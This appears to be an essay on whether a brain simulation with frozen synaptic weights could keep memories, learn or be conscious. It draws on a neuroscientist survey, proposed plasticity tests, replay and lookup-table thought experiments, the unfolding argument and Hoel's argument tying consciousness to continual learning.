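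Brinz's criteria for the brain include plasticity because the Izhikevich and Edelman model does. They also require parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses, spiking potentials, dynamics based on ion transport, synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes, and the right connections. He thinks existing devices meet each criterion separately, except possibly the one for connections. In one such device, dopamine from living cells changes the strength of the junction between the cells and an organic electronic device.

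Brinz also discusses duplicating a computation, where the material doesn't matter. The standard equation for an artificial neuron is

$$a_j = \phi_j\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ji}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of each input, $w_{ji}$ is its weight and $\phi_j$ turns the weighted sum into an output. Brinz's example of a duplicate is a machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys. The movements of the levers correspond to activity, and the positions of the pulleys correspond to weights. The equation contains no rule for changing $w_{ji}$, so the machine can duplicate the network even if nobody ever moves a pulley.

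### What neuroscientists believe about stored memories

A brain simulation that cannot learn can keep old memories only if the scan captures whatever stores them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about this between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had worked on the physical basis of memory, and 279 were named on abstracts at COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. Response rates were low, at 12.1% and 7.3% respectively, even though the researchers paid people for completing the survey. About a quarter of those who started did not finish.

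The main finding of Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey is that 70.5% of respondents agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory is mainly which neurons connect and how strongly, not finer details inside the cells. The survey statement assumed that memories have a structural basis and addressed only what it consists of. Fewer respondents, 45.6%, agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain would in theory be enough to read out one specific, non-trivial memory, such as a route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed, even though the imagined snapshot included individual biomolecules, far more detail than any connectome records. When the researchers asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity.

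The survey also asked about a brain preserved by an ideal version of aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperatures. This stops all activity but should keep the structure. Participants gave these median probabilities:

| Possibility | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
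| Someone could in theory build an emulation from it that reproduces the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings from other members of the species | 40% |
| The same, using recordings from the individual's own brain cells | 62% |

The answers clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few participants held a view close to the 41% median. The memory researchers had a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to predict that other neuroscientists would give answers similar to their own (a correlation of 0.76), so one neuroscientist's account of what the field believes may not be reliable.

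None of these questions asked whether an emulation needs plasticity. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's, so the emulation would have to learn if the comparison lasted long enough. But "long-term memory behaviour" could mean recalling old memories, forming new ones or both. Someone who thinks a preserved brain keeps its memories could consistently believe that a copy with fixed weights would remember its past but learn nothing new.

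Differences in definition may also explain some of the disagreement about timing. The median participant expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. These forecasts are much more optimistic than the median participant's, but a model that meets a minimum standard without plasticity is much easier to build than one whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the animal's.

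A survey can show whether neuroscientists agree, but not whether they are right. A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store memories. The survey is good evidence against such a consensus, though most participants leaned toward that view. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memory, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Surveying more neuroscientists won't supply it if they all rely on the same incomplete evidence.

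According to the podcast Brain Inspired, a group called Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a non-trivial memory from a connectome, a map of synaptic connections. Success would be strong evidence that a connectome can preserve a memory. It wouldn't show that a simulation built from the connectome could form new memories, because reading a stored memory doesn't require any synapse to change.

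### Four tests for missing plasticity

To test whether a simulation can learn, an experimenter has to change its history and see whether it responds differently. Four tests would cover the main possibilities. Each needs a comparison with real animals to check that the species can do the task.

The first is habituation, tested by repeating a harmless stimulus, such as sugar, at intervals. A full response to a new stimulus at the end helps to rule out a general loss of responsiveness. The experimenter should also repeat the original stimulus after an hour, because a temporary shortage of transmitter at a synapse could also weaken the response, but that effect would disappear within minutes.

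Conditioning tests whether the simulation can learn that two things go together. One copy receives an odour paired with a shock, and a second receives the same number of odours and shocks at separate times. If only the first copy then avoids the odour, the pairing must have caused the change. Both copies can start in exactly the same state, which is impossible with two animals, so the test is unusually well controlled.

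In the reversal test, the experimenter first pairs odour A with shocks and presents odour B without them, then switches the two. The test can expose a learning rule that works in only one direction. Suppose both odours initially make an approach neuron fire ten spikes, and training can only weaken synapses. After the first stage, A produces seven spikes and B still produces ten, so the simulation prefers B. If the second stage weakens B's synapses by the same amount, both odours produce seven spikes and the simulation has no preference, whereas an animal that had learned the reversal would prefer A. To match the animal, the model might need a way to restore A's synapses when A comes without a shock.

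The last test is whether the simulation retains what it learned after its activity stops. The experimenter trains the simulation, sets every voltage and firing rate to its resting value, waits a few simulated minutes for any short-term plasticity to fade, and tests it again. A rough human parallel is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that long-term memories can survive this procedure. A simulation that loses everything it learned when its activity stops therefore stores memories differently from how people store long-term ones.

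The table shows what we should expect from four kinds of simulation, assuming that learning in the fourth depends on a suitable rule:

| Test | Copy with no plasticity | Copy with only short-term plasticity | Fixed-weight network designed to learn | Copy with long-term plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No lasting decline | May decline, but recovers within minutes | Declines | Declines |
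| Conditioning | Fails | Probably fails, or forgets within minutes | Passes | Passes |
| Reversal | Fails | Probably fails | Passes | Passes if the rule can undo earlier learning |
| Retention after silence | Nothing to retain | Nothing to retain | Forgets | Remembers |

The fourth test is necessary because the first three can't distinguish a network that learns through its activity from one that learns through its synapses. A simulation that passes all four might still store what it learned in the electrical properties of its neurons. To check, the experimenter can restore the synaptic weights to their values before training, change nothing else, and present the odour again. If the simulation no longer avoids the odour, the memory depended on the changed weights.

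## Thought experiments about replayed and frozen brains

Tests of habituation or conditioning can show whether a simulation learns, but not whether it has experiences. Philosophers and neuroscientists have explored that question through thought experiments in which a brain or machine loses its ability to respond differently while its activity stays the same. A frozen brain also loses some of that ability, so it matters which of these arguments apply to it.

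### Replaying a green light

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine a woman who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Experimenters record every spike in every neuron of her brain as she does so. They then test the hypothesis that these spikes cause her experience of green by putting the same spikes back into the same neurons in three steps.

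In Step 1, every neuron gets a voltage clamp, a device that injects whatever current will keep the neuron at its recorded voltage, regardless of its inputs. The woman presses the button again because her motor neurons fire as before. During the recording, a spike in neuron A helped make neuron B fire. Now both fire at the same times as before, but the clamps cause both spikes.

In Step 2, the experimenters block every synapse in her brain. They have given her neurons receptors that stop working under light, and they now switch the light on. Her neurons still fire on schedule because the clamps don't need the synapses. In Step 3, surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both pieces. They could go on cutting until her brain was a collection of single neurons in different places, each firing at the right moments.

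| When her experience of green ends | What this verdict commits one to |
|---|---|
| Step 1, replay | Giving up the hypothesis, because the same spikes occur with and without the experience |
| Step 2, blocked synapses | Giving up the hypothesis, because something at the synapses matters even when it has no effect on the spikes |
| Step 3, when surgeons cut the tissue | Explaining why a scalpel matters if blocking every synapse did not |
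| Step 3, when they move the tissue away | Accepting that the distance between neurons matters, perhaps even between large and small brains |
| Never | Accepting that scattered neurons with no contact can share an experience |

Step 1 seems the most reasonable place to stop. Arnold Zuboff had described a similar scattered brain in 1981, and Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, explains why such a brain does not keep the original's "pattern of activity". In an ordinary brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but in the scattered brain B fires whatever A does. Neurons get their roles from their effects on one another, so a brain without those effects has no pattern in the relevant sense.

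Gidon and colleagues offer a comparison with the heart that counts against stopping at Step 1. If experimenters replayed the recorded activity of every cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer made one another contract. One possible reason a brain might be different is that pumping is defined by its result, the movement of blood, while experience may depend on how the activity comes about. But this assumes much of what the thought experiment is meant to test.

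Whether replay preserves experience would matter in laboratory experiments on animals. If it does, replaying the brain activity of an animal in pain would hurt the animal again. Otherwise, the animal would feel nothing during the replay, even if it struggled.

### A machine with idle parts

During replay, the neurons no longer cause one another to fire, and the brain can no longer respond differently if the light turns red. Maudlin separates these two losses in his main argument, which is against the view that running the right program is enough for an experience such as a toothache.

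He starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the program. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. If we know what the troughs contain at the start, we can work out every step Klara will take. Maudlin uses this to design a second machine, Olympia, that does as little as possible:

1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara would visit them. If Klara would visit a trough twice, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe.
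2. An arm moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara would have done. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain.
3. Each trough gets a float, set at the expected water level. A chain runs from the float to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds at the stage Klara would have reached by then.

If the third trough is full when the arm reaches it but should be empty, the float rises, the chain pulls out the block, the third copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. Olympia therefore does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain at the start. But if the troughs contain what Maudlin expected, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays still, and the arm completes the run by itself.

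If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one while the arm moves with the idle copies attached. If experience also requires a non-trivial computation, the arm alone has no toothache, because it does the same thing for every input. But the physical activity is the same with or without the idle copies, and Maudlin holds that what someone experiences at a given time depends on the physical activity at that time. These claims can't all be true, and he concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

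Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each idle copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a block came out, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. On the computational view, the toothache should stop, even though the metal did not affect anything that moved.

He then applies the argument to a brain that is recorded twice. The recordings match spike for spike, but after the first one, someone cuts a synapse that plays no part in either. Someone who thinks that computation produces experience would have to allow that the person might have been conscious during only one of the recordings, which most of us would find very hard to believe. An unused capacity to learn looks similar to the unused synapse. If a synapse was not going to change during an experience, it is unclear why its ability to change should affect that experience.

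### Do unused capacities matter?

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) illustrates why he thinks unused transitions matter. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but he argues that neither would be a cognitive system, because neither could function in more than one way.

This explains why Olympia's arm doesn't run Klara's program by itself, but not how motionless machinery could contribute to a toothache. Chalmers says in a footnote that Maudlin's argument needs an in-depth treatment of its own. *Conscious Computations* instead replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

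Chalmers also considers requiring that the same causal mechanism underlie each kind of step in a program, though he leaves the details open. He means this to exclude some other strange machines, but it might also exclude Olympia, since the arm carries out a step when the input is as expected and a copy of Klara carries out the same step when it isn't. A brain would come closer to meeting the requirement, because largely the same synapses carry its signals whatever the input. Maudlin allows that experience may require the right unused capacities, as long as the active parts of the system supply them directly.

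Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the objection without adding any unusual machinery. He imagines a robot that supposedly experiences red as it looks at a red square. Engineers delete the parts of its program that it doesn't use while looking at the square, one at a time, until the program can follow only one sequence of steps. If the final robot has no experience of red, deleting unused code must at some point have weakened or ended that experience.

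Chalmers objected that the final robot is like a clockwork toy, because it no longer responds to its input. Bishop answers that a robot whose camera link was broken would also report red whatever was in front of it, and we wouldn't conclude that it had lost its experience. This answer seems weaker than the deletion argument, because the robot with the broken link would still respond if someone changed the image stored inside it, while the clockwork robot would not. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain would still respond to stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex.

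In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a simpler case than Olympia. Their network had two inputs and five neurons. A green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a clamp that injected current only when a neuron's voltage departed from the recording.

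When Gidon and colleagues showed the network a red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it a green light, the clamp injected no current. The neurons made one another fire just as they would have without the clamp, but the network could no longer have responded differently to red. The researchers call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" and argue that if computation produces experience, the clamp could change or end an experience while doing nothing to the brain.

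Someone who thinks that experience depends on neurons actually affecting one another can treat the two kinds of replay differently. On this view, the whole-brain replay ends the experience because the clamps override every interaction, while the idle clamp does not affect it. Someone who thinks unused capacities matter must accept that either kind could end the experience.

### Looking up the right answers

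A system can also respond to many different inputs without the processing that normally produces such responses. Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. Whenever the person types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build this machine, because 30 symbols allow about $10^{1477}$ strings of 1,000 characters, and even the small fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

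The machine would seem to learn. If the person says her name is Ann and asks forty minutes later what it is, the machine answers "Ann" because its programmers listed a conversation in which that happened. It keeps a record of the exchange and could pass a memory test at any point before the list runs out. A frozen copy of a person might understand the question much as the original person did, but it would probably have forgotten the name after forty minutes. Passing tests of learning is therefore weak evidence of a mind unless we also know how the system produces its answers.

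In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour alone shows this. If he is right, the machine doesn't show that internal processing matters. But it would still be odd to conclude that a machine searching a list of replies has a toothache because the list includes complaints about one.

### Why objections to replay may not carry over

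The table compares replay and lookup with simulations that have changing or fixed weights. The fixed-weight simulation is assumed to be a copy of an animal's brain rather than a network designed to learn through its activity.

| | Replay | Lookup table | Fixed-weight simulation | Plastic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to new input | None | Only if the programmers listed it | Yes | Yes |
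| Internal causal interaction | None between neurons | A search through a list | Neurons affect one another | Neurons affect one another and change their synapses |
| Memory in activity | None | None, but it keeps a record of past inputs | While the activity lasts | While the activity lasts |
| Lasting learning | None | Behaves as if it learns, until the list runs out | None | Yes, with a suitable learning rule |

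The main objections to replay are that the replayed neurons don't affect one another and that the replay can follow only one path. Neither objection applies to a fixed-weight simulation. If a simulated neuron stops firing, the neurons it excites receive less input, and if the light turns red, the simulation responds to red. A fitted model that receives input also responds to red, although its internal interactions may be quite unlike the brain's.

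A replayed brain might keep the plasticity that a frozen brain lacks. In Step 1, the woman's synapses still release transmitter, and the neurons on both sides fire at their original times. If her synapses follow a spike-timing rule, some of them might change much as they did the first time. She might remember the green light afterwards, even if she didn't experience it during the replay. In a frozen brain, neurons affect one another but synapses never change. So if a replayed brain lacks experience because its neurons don't interact, that is no reason to think a frozen brain lacks experience too.

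Other objections apply to all four systems when they run on a computer. John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest pizza. If he was right, adding plasticity to a simulation wouldn't give it a mind.

The fixed-weight simulation has still lost some unused capacities, because it can't follow any path that requires a weight to change. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that unused capacities matter could think this loss is important, but they would need to explain why the capacity to learn matters in addition to the capacity to respond to a red light.

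### Freezing a living brain

A thought experiment about a living brain can separate the question of plasticity from doubts about computers. While a woman looks at a green light, experimenters switch on a device that holds every synaptic weight in her brain at its current value. Her neurons still fire and affect one another, and her cells still replace worn-out molecules.

Even 100 milliseconds could make a difference if the device stops short-term plasticity. In the five-neuron network, each spike halves a synapse's strength, which then recovers with a time constant of one second. If a rested synapse carries two spikes 50 milliseconds apart, the second has about 52% of the effect of the first, but with frozen weights it would have the full effect. Gidon and colleagues included this weakening to prevent runaway excitation, so a brain without it might go into something like a seizure. A seizure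 could end her experience, but only by disrupting her brain's activity.

Suppose instead that the device stops only long-term plasticity. In Bi and Poo's experiment, each pairing strengthened a synapse by less than 1% on average, if all the pairings contributed equally. Few synapses would change much in 100 milliseconds. If none of her synaptic weights was going to change in that time anyway, the device does nothing, like the clamp when the light was green.

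If her experience nevertheless ended, it would be because she had lost a capacity she wasn't using. It would return when the device switched off, and she could never notice or report the gap, because her brain would have done exactly what it would have done without the device. Even someone who agrees with Chalmers could deny that her experience would end, by saying that only capacities to respond within those 100 milliseconds matter to what she experiences during them.

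The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's claim that consciousness requires ongoing learning may seem more plausible over a minute than in the 100-millisecond case, because the device would prevent some real changes. But if her experience ends during the minute, a defender of the claim has to say which missing change ends it. If it is a change that would have come after 30 seconds, she could have been conscious until then without it. If the absence of that change also means she was not conscious during the first second, then later events determine whether she was conscious earlier.

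Her experience might instead fade gradually. But her activity would at first stay close to normal, so she would keep reporting a bright green light as her experience dimmed. If so, an attentive, clear-headed person could be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible in his fading qualia argument, which Mogensen disputes.

After a year with frozen weights, she would have no lasting memory of anything since the device came on, unless her brain had stored it outside her synapses. Without homeostatic plasticity, her neurons' firing rates could also have drifted out of range, or her brain could have got stuck in one steady pattern of activity, as some of Clark and Abbott's frozen networks did. She might well lose consciousness then, but the immediate cause would again be her brain's activity.

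Suppose her activity is still normal when the year ends, and that she has an exact duplicate, with the same weights and voltages, whose weights the experimenters freeze only at that moment. If both receive the same input and we ignore noise, the two brains do the same things and have the same capacities for the next 100 milliseconds. If the duplicate sees green, it is hard to deny that the woman does too. Denying it would mean that her experience depends on how long ago her synapses last changed, even though nothing in her brain now differs from the duplicate's. The same comparison works over several seconds, in case an experience takes that long. So anyone who thinks experience survives a brief freeze has a strong reason to think it can survive a long one, provided the activity stays normal.

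One might reply that a brief freeze is different because she will soon be able to learn again. Brette's *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails* raises a related problem for integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the ways a system's parts could affect one another. According to Brette, the theory implies that someone whose colour neurons are silent but working sees grey, while someone without those neurons has no experience of colour. He imagines experimenters silencing the neurons by cooling them for a random length of time. The neurons could have been in a different state, so by the theory the person should see grey, yet nothing in the person reflects why the neurons are silent.

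The same problem arises for frozen weights. If the woman still counts as able to learn because the experimenters will switch the device off in 100 milliseconds, then her present experience depends on their plans. If she can't learn while the device is on, then a brief freeze, while it lasts, removes the same capacity as a permanent one.

The remaining answer is that freezing her weights would never by itself end her experience. Anyone who gives this answer must accept that a person could be conscious for a year without any experience leaving a lasting trace in her synapses. They can still deny that the replayed brain is conscious, because neurons in the frozen brain, unlike those in the replayed one, still affect one another. They can also deny that a fixed-weight simulation is conscious, since a computer might lack something else that experience requires.

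## Whether theories of consciousness require learning

Some theorists would deny that a person could stay conscious with frozen synapses, because they think consciousness depends on learning. Hoel's version of this claim grew out of a dispute about whether certain theories of consciousness are testable. The dispute began with an argument about networks that contain loops.

### The unfolding argument

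Researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them. In a masking experiment, for example, a screen briefly shows an arrow and then a second shape that can make the arrow invisible, and participants report what they saw. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger et al., 2019) claims that such reports can't support any theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, meaning a particular way a system's parts affect one another.

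Two well-known theories link consciousness to loops in a network. Integrated information theory (IIT) measures consciousness with a number, $\phi$, which is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel in only one direction, and always above zero in a recurrent network, which has loops. Recurrent processing theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when signals return from higher areas to lower ones.

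A very small network is enough to see the problem. Take a neuron that keeps half its activity from one step to the next and adds any new input $u_t$:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t$$

If the neuron starts at rest and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, its activity goes from 1 to 0.5 to 1.25. It needs a loop to do this, because its own activity is one of its inputs. But a network without loops can take the same three inputs and compute

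$$y = u_3 + 0.5\,u_2 + 0.25\,u_1$$

which is also 1.25. This is an example of unfolding. Doerig and colleagues cite proofs that feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, though they often need many more neurons than a recurrent network would. So for any recurrent system that reports seeing an arrow, there is a possible feedforward system that gives the same reports.

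If surgeons replaced the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that received and sent the same spikes as the original tissue, the rest of her brain would work as before. She would still say that she hears the rain and enjoys it. A causal structure theorist who accepts that she still hears the rain has to give up the theory, while one who denies it can't point to any experiment that would show a difference. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science.

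An engineer can also raise a feedforward network's $\phi$ as high as they like without changing its behavior. They insert a recurrent device with very high $\phi$, then add another feedforward stage that undoes the device's effect on the output. Doerig and colleagues describe a machine, built by a similar method, that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Supporters of IIT accept the mathematics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that a feedforward system could do everything a conscious system does and still be unconscious. Doerig and colleagues reply that this is circular, because we would have no reason to believe it unless we already believed IIT. A supporter might answer that we should test the theory on people first and then extend it to machines. IIT has some evidence of this kind, since an approximate measure of $\phi$ is high when people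 are awake and low when they are in a coma. But an awake brain also processes much more information, and it must do so with a limited number of neurons, which favours loops. We can't tell from these measurements whether consciousness depends on the loops or on what they help the brain to do.

The argument also depends on what counts as a system's function. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that both theories allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right network structure, so they may be compatible with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. On this reading, the disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of a system's function should include. If the description includes how the parts respond to one another, an unfolded network does not have the same function as the original.

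### Unfolding a network that learns

The neuron with the loop had a fixed weight. Suppose instead that the weight, which is the share of activity the neuron keeps, rises by 0.1 after each run of three inputs, from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7. If we repeat the inputs 1, 0 and 1, letting the activity die away between runs, the final values are 1.25, 1.36 and 1.49. The feedforward network still gives 1.25 each time.

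In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2025), O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger argue that rapid plasticity breaks the equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks. (Schurger also co-wrote the original argument.) Their central theorem, according to Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, is that no static feedforward network can match a plastic recurrent network over unbounded time. The recurrent network keeps changing in response to its input, so the function it computes may also change over time.

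The words "unbounded time" matter because a larger feedforward network could receive all nine inputs from the three runs, identify which run it was in, and give the right answer each time. More generally, we can unfold a plastic network for a fixed number of steps by treating its weights as part of its state. The unfolded copy is much larger than it would be without plasticity, because each layer has to pass on the weights as well as the activity. For 1,000 neurons that all connect to one another, unfolding 100 steps takes about 100,000 values if the weights are fixed and at least 100 million if they change.

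O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues also have proofs about information, growing complexity and limited resources. If a network can receive one of two inputs at each step, there are about $10^{30}$ possible histories after 100 steps, too many for anyone to build a system that stores a separate response for each. But as Hoel (2026) points out in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, many of their proofs depend on such limits, so they do not rule out an infinite static system that contains every possible history. These limits matter to anyone who wants to build a feedforward replacement for a brain, but they may not matter if the unfolding argument only needs the replacement to be possible in principle.

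Unfolding ordinary recurrent networks also runs into resource limits. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a network the size of a human brain might take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. Time limits also apply to networks without plasticity. *Consciousness*, an article about IIT, notes that the equivalence holds for computations with a maximum number of time steps. For example, in a recurrent network with fixed weights, one pulse could switch on a loop that then stays active forever. The output of a feedforward copy with 1,000 layers can depend only on the last 1,000 steps, so it will eventually stop reflecting whether there was ever a pulse. Hoel makes a related criticism, that the proofs do not fully separate the contribution of plasticity from that of recurrence.

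Another of their proofs concerns perturbations. If an experimenter damages or alters part of a recurrent network, the rest can respond through its loops, and a plastic network may repair itself. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded copies tend to behave differently from the original after such interventions and can't repair themselves. A speaker at the Asia Pacific Consciousness Network similarly argued that the equivalence may hold only for static functions, not for patterns over time or reactions to changes in structure. Doerig and colleagues would treat electrode stimulation as another input, so one could build a feedforward network that responds correctly to a known list of stimulations. It is less clear that this works for every way of cutting or rewiring the network, since the two networks have different parts.

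These proofs therefore seem to restrict the unfolding argument without defeating it. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues write that their results do not show that recurrence or plasticity is necessary for consciousness, only that the unfolding argument doesn't prevent researchers from investigating whether either matters. The results concern plasticity on the timescale of perception, so they give little reason to treat a simulation as unconscious if it has short-term plasticity but lacks the slower kind.

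O'Reilly-Shah makes a stronger claim in his own theory, State Space Theory. The theory starts from a mathematical result about reconstructing a system from measurements at different times. For example, one photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is moving, but two taken in quick succession do. O'Reilly-Shah proposes that loops in the brain combine present and past signals in a similar way, and that consciousness is this process in a hierarchy of plastic recurrent networks. A simulation with fixed weights would lack the plasticity he requires. But some of the mathematics he cites comes from reservoir computing, where the recurrent network usually has fixed weights and only the output connections are trained. The reconstruction may therefore not need plasticity, in which case he would need another reason to require it.

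### Hoel's argument for continual learning

Hoel generalises the unfolding argument, building on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner. A researcher testing a theory of consciousness takes measurements $o$ of a system. The researcher uses the theory to predict the system's experience, $pred(o)$, from data about its workings. The researcher also infers the experience, $inf(o)$, from reports or other behaviour, and checks whether the two agree.

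Now let $S$ be a substitution that replaces the system with another one that behaves in the same way. The inference stays the same, but the prediction may change:

$$inf(S(o)) = inf(o), \qquad pred(S(o)) \ne pred(o)$$

If the theory's prediction agreed with the inference before the substitution, it can't agree afterwards. Hoel holds that a theory is false if such substitutions make all or nearly all its predictions wrong. Basing the predictions on behaviour alone avoids this, but then the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory. Hoel calls such theories trivial. His main example is behaviourism, on which anything that acts conscious is conscious.

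Doerig and colleagues had exempted functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many processes. Hoel thinks these theories face the same problem. Any behaviour that a computer can produce has a shortest program that produces it, and this program may have no workspace. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes when this program replaces another with the same behaviour, the change counts against the theory, but if the prediction is the same for every program with that behaviour, the theory is trivial.

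Functionalists could deny that behaviour is equally good evidence in all these cases. If we know that a machine looks up its answers in a list, we have reason to discount its claim to see red, much as we would discount a recording. Defenders of global workspace theory could use this reply to justify different verdicts on a person and a lookup table, and defenders of IIT could use it to justify different verdicts on recurrent and feedforward networks. Someone who accepts the reply for only one theory should explain why it doesn't work for the other.

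Hoel's proposed solution is a theory based on learning, whose predictions he thinks would be neither independent of behaviour nor fixed by it. A lookup table without any record of past inputs can't replace an animal that learns, because it can't change its responses as the animal does. But learning doesn't always show in behaviour at once. An animal may learn the layout of a maze long before it has any reason to use it. Two systems could therefore behave alike for a time while only one was learning, so the theory isn't trivial. They would differ in some later test, and Hoel thinks this is close enough to experimental evidence to keep the theory testable.

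Block's machine, which has a list of all sensible conversations, is a difficult case for this argument because it behaves as if it learns. Hoel would exclude it as a substitute for a person because its input is the entire conversation, whereas a person receives only the latest remark. But a box containing both the machine and its record of the conversation would also receive only one remark at a time.

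Hoel accepts that a system can learn by changing an internal memory. If the box counts as learning, a theory based on learning of any kind can't use learning to distinguish the box from a person. If the theory instead requires changes in synapses, it makes different predictions about the box and the person even though they behave the same way, which is the problem Hoel wanted to avoid. A fixed-weight network designed with Cotter and Conwell's method to learn raises the same difficulty without needing an impossibly long list.

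Hoel acknowledges that he has ruled out only static substitutes for a learning system. He suggests that real learning might not involve a separate memory that the system reads and writes, but this is speculative. He also allows that some property other than learning might solve the problem. So even if the rest of the argument works, it makes learning only one promising basis for a testable theory of consciousness.

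### Is a fixed-weight simulation static?

Hoel's argument is aimed mainly at language models. Their weights stay fixed after training, and they receive the earlier conversation again each time they reply. A brain simulation with fixed weights differs from these models because its activity carries over from one input to the next.

Under Hoel's definition, a system is static if identical inputs at different times cannot produce different outputs. He excludes differences due to randomness or to internal changes that the inputs did not cause. We can test this definition on the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, in which a single spike through 100 excitatory synapses is not enough to make a resting neuron fire. If an identical spike arrives 10 milliseconds later, while the effects of the first persist, the voltage reaches the threshold of 7 millivolts above rest and the neuron fires. Without the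 threshold, the voltage would have peaked at about 7.8 millivolts above rest.

The same input produced silence once and a spike once, and an earlier input caused the difference. The fly model is therefore not static by Hoel's definition, although no weight has changed and hardly anyone would say it has learned. If the second spike arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, the first spike's effect has almost disappeared and the neuron stays silent.

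Here is how the definition applies to several systems:

| System | Can earlier input change a later response? | Static by Hoel's definition? | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table without a record | No | Yes | No effect |
| Replay | No | Yes | No effect |
| Shiu fly model | Yes, through voltage and recent input | No | A fraction of a second, or longer if activity circulates in a loop |
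| Fixed-weight network designed to learn | Yes, through activity in its loops | No | While the activity lasts |
| Block's machine with its record inside | Yes, through the record | No | Until the list runs out |
| Brain with long-term plasticity | Yes, through activity and synapses | No | Years |

Hoel could require a change that outlasts the activity that caused it. The fly model would then count as static, as would the fixed-weight network designed to learn. But his argument doesn't support this stricter requirement. It relies on static systems responding the same way each time, and the fixed-weight network can respond differently after hours of training if its activity lasts that long. He would also have to say what counts as activity, because once we treat weights as state variables, the same equations can describe a stored value as either a weight or a firing rate.

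Hoel's case against consciousness in language models depends on replacing each model with a static network and then with a lookup table that has the same inputs and outputs, so language models aren't a reliable guide to brain simulations. A brain simulation might have a similar replacement for a limited time from a known starting state, but the replacement would have to receive its past inputs or carry them forward in some form. If that disqualifies it as a substitute for a learning brain, it should also disqualify it as a substitute for a simulation with persistent activity. So on Hoel's own definition, his argument doesn't clearly show that a fixed-weight brain simulation is unconscious.

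### Amnesia and gaps in learning

People with severe amnesia seem to be an obvious counterexample to Hoel's claim. Hoel does not discuss them, but the best reply on his behalf is that Henry Molaison, who had severe amnesia, could still learn skills and even a few facts. Molaison's case therefore doesn't refute the claim that every experience changes the brain somehow.

Hoel suggests that an experience may need to leave a trace to be an experience at all. He cites evidence that hippocampal neurons can develop a preference for a place after a single trial and that significant plasticity can occur within seconds. The brain can therefore change quickly enough for his suggestion to be possible, but this evidence does not establish that experience stops if the change is prevented.

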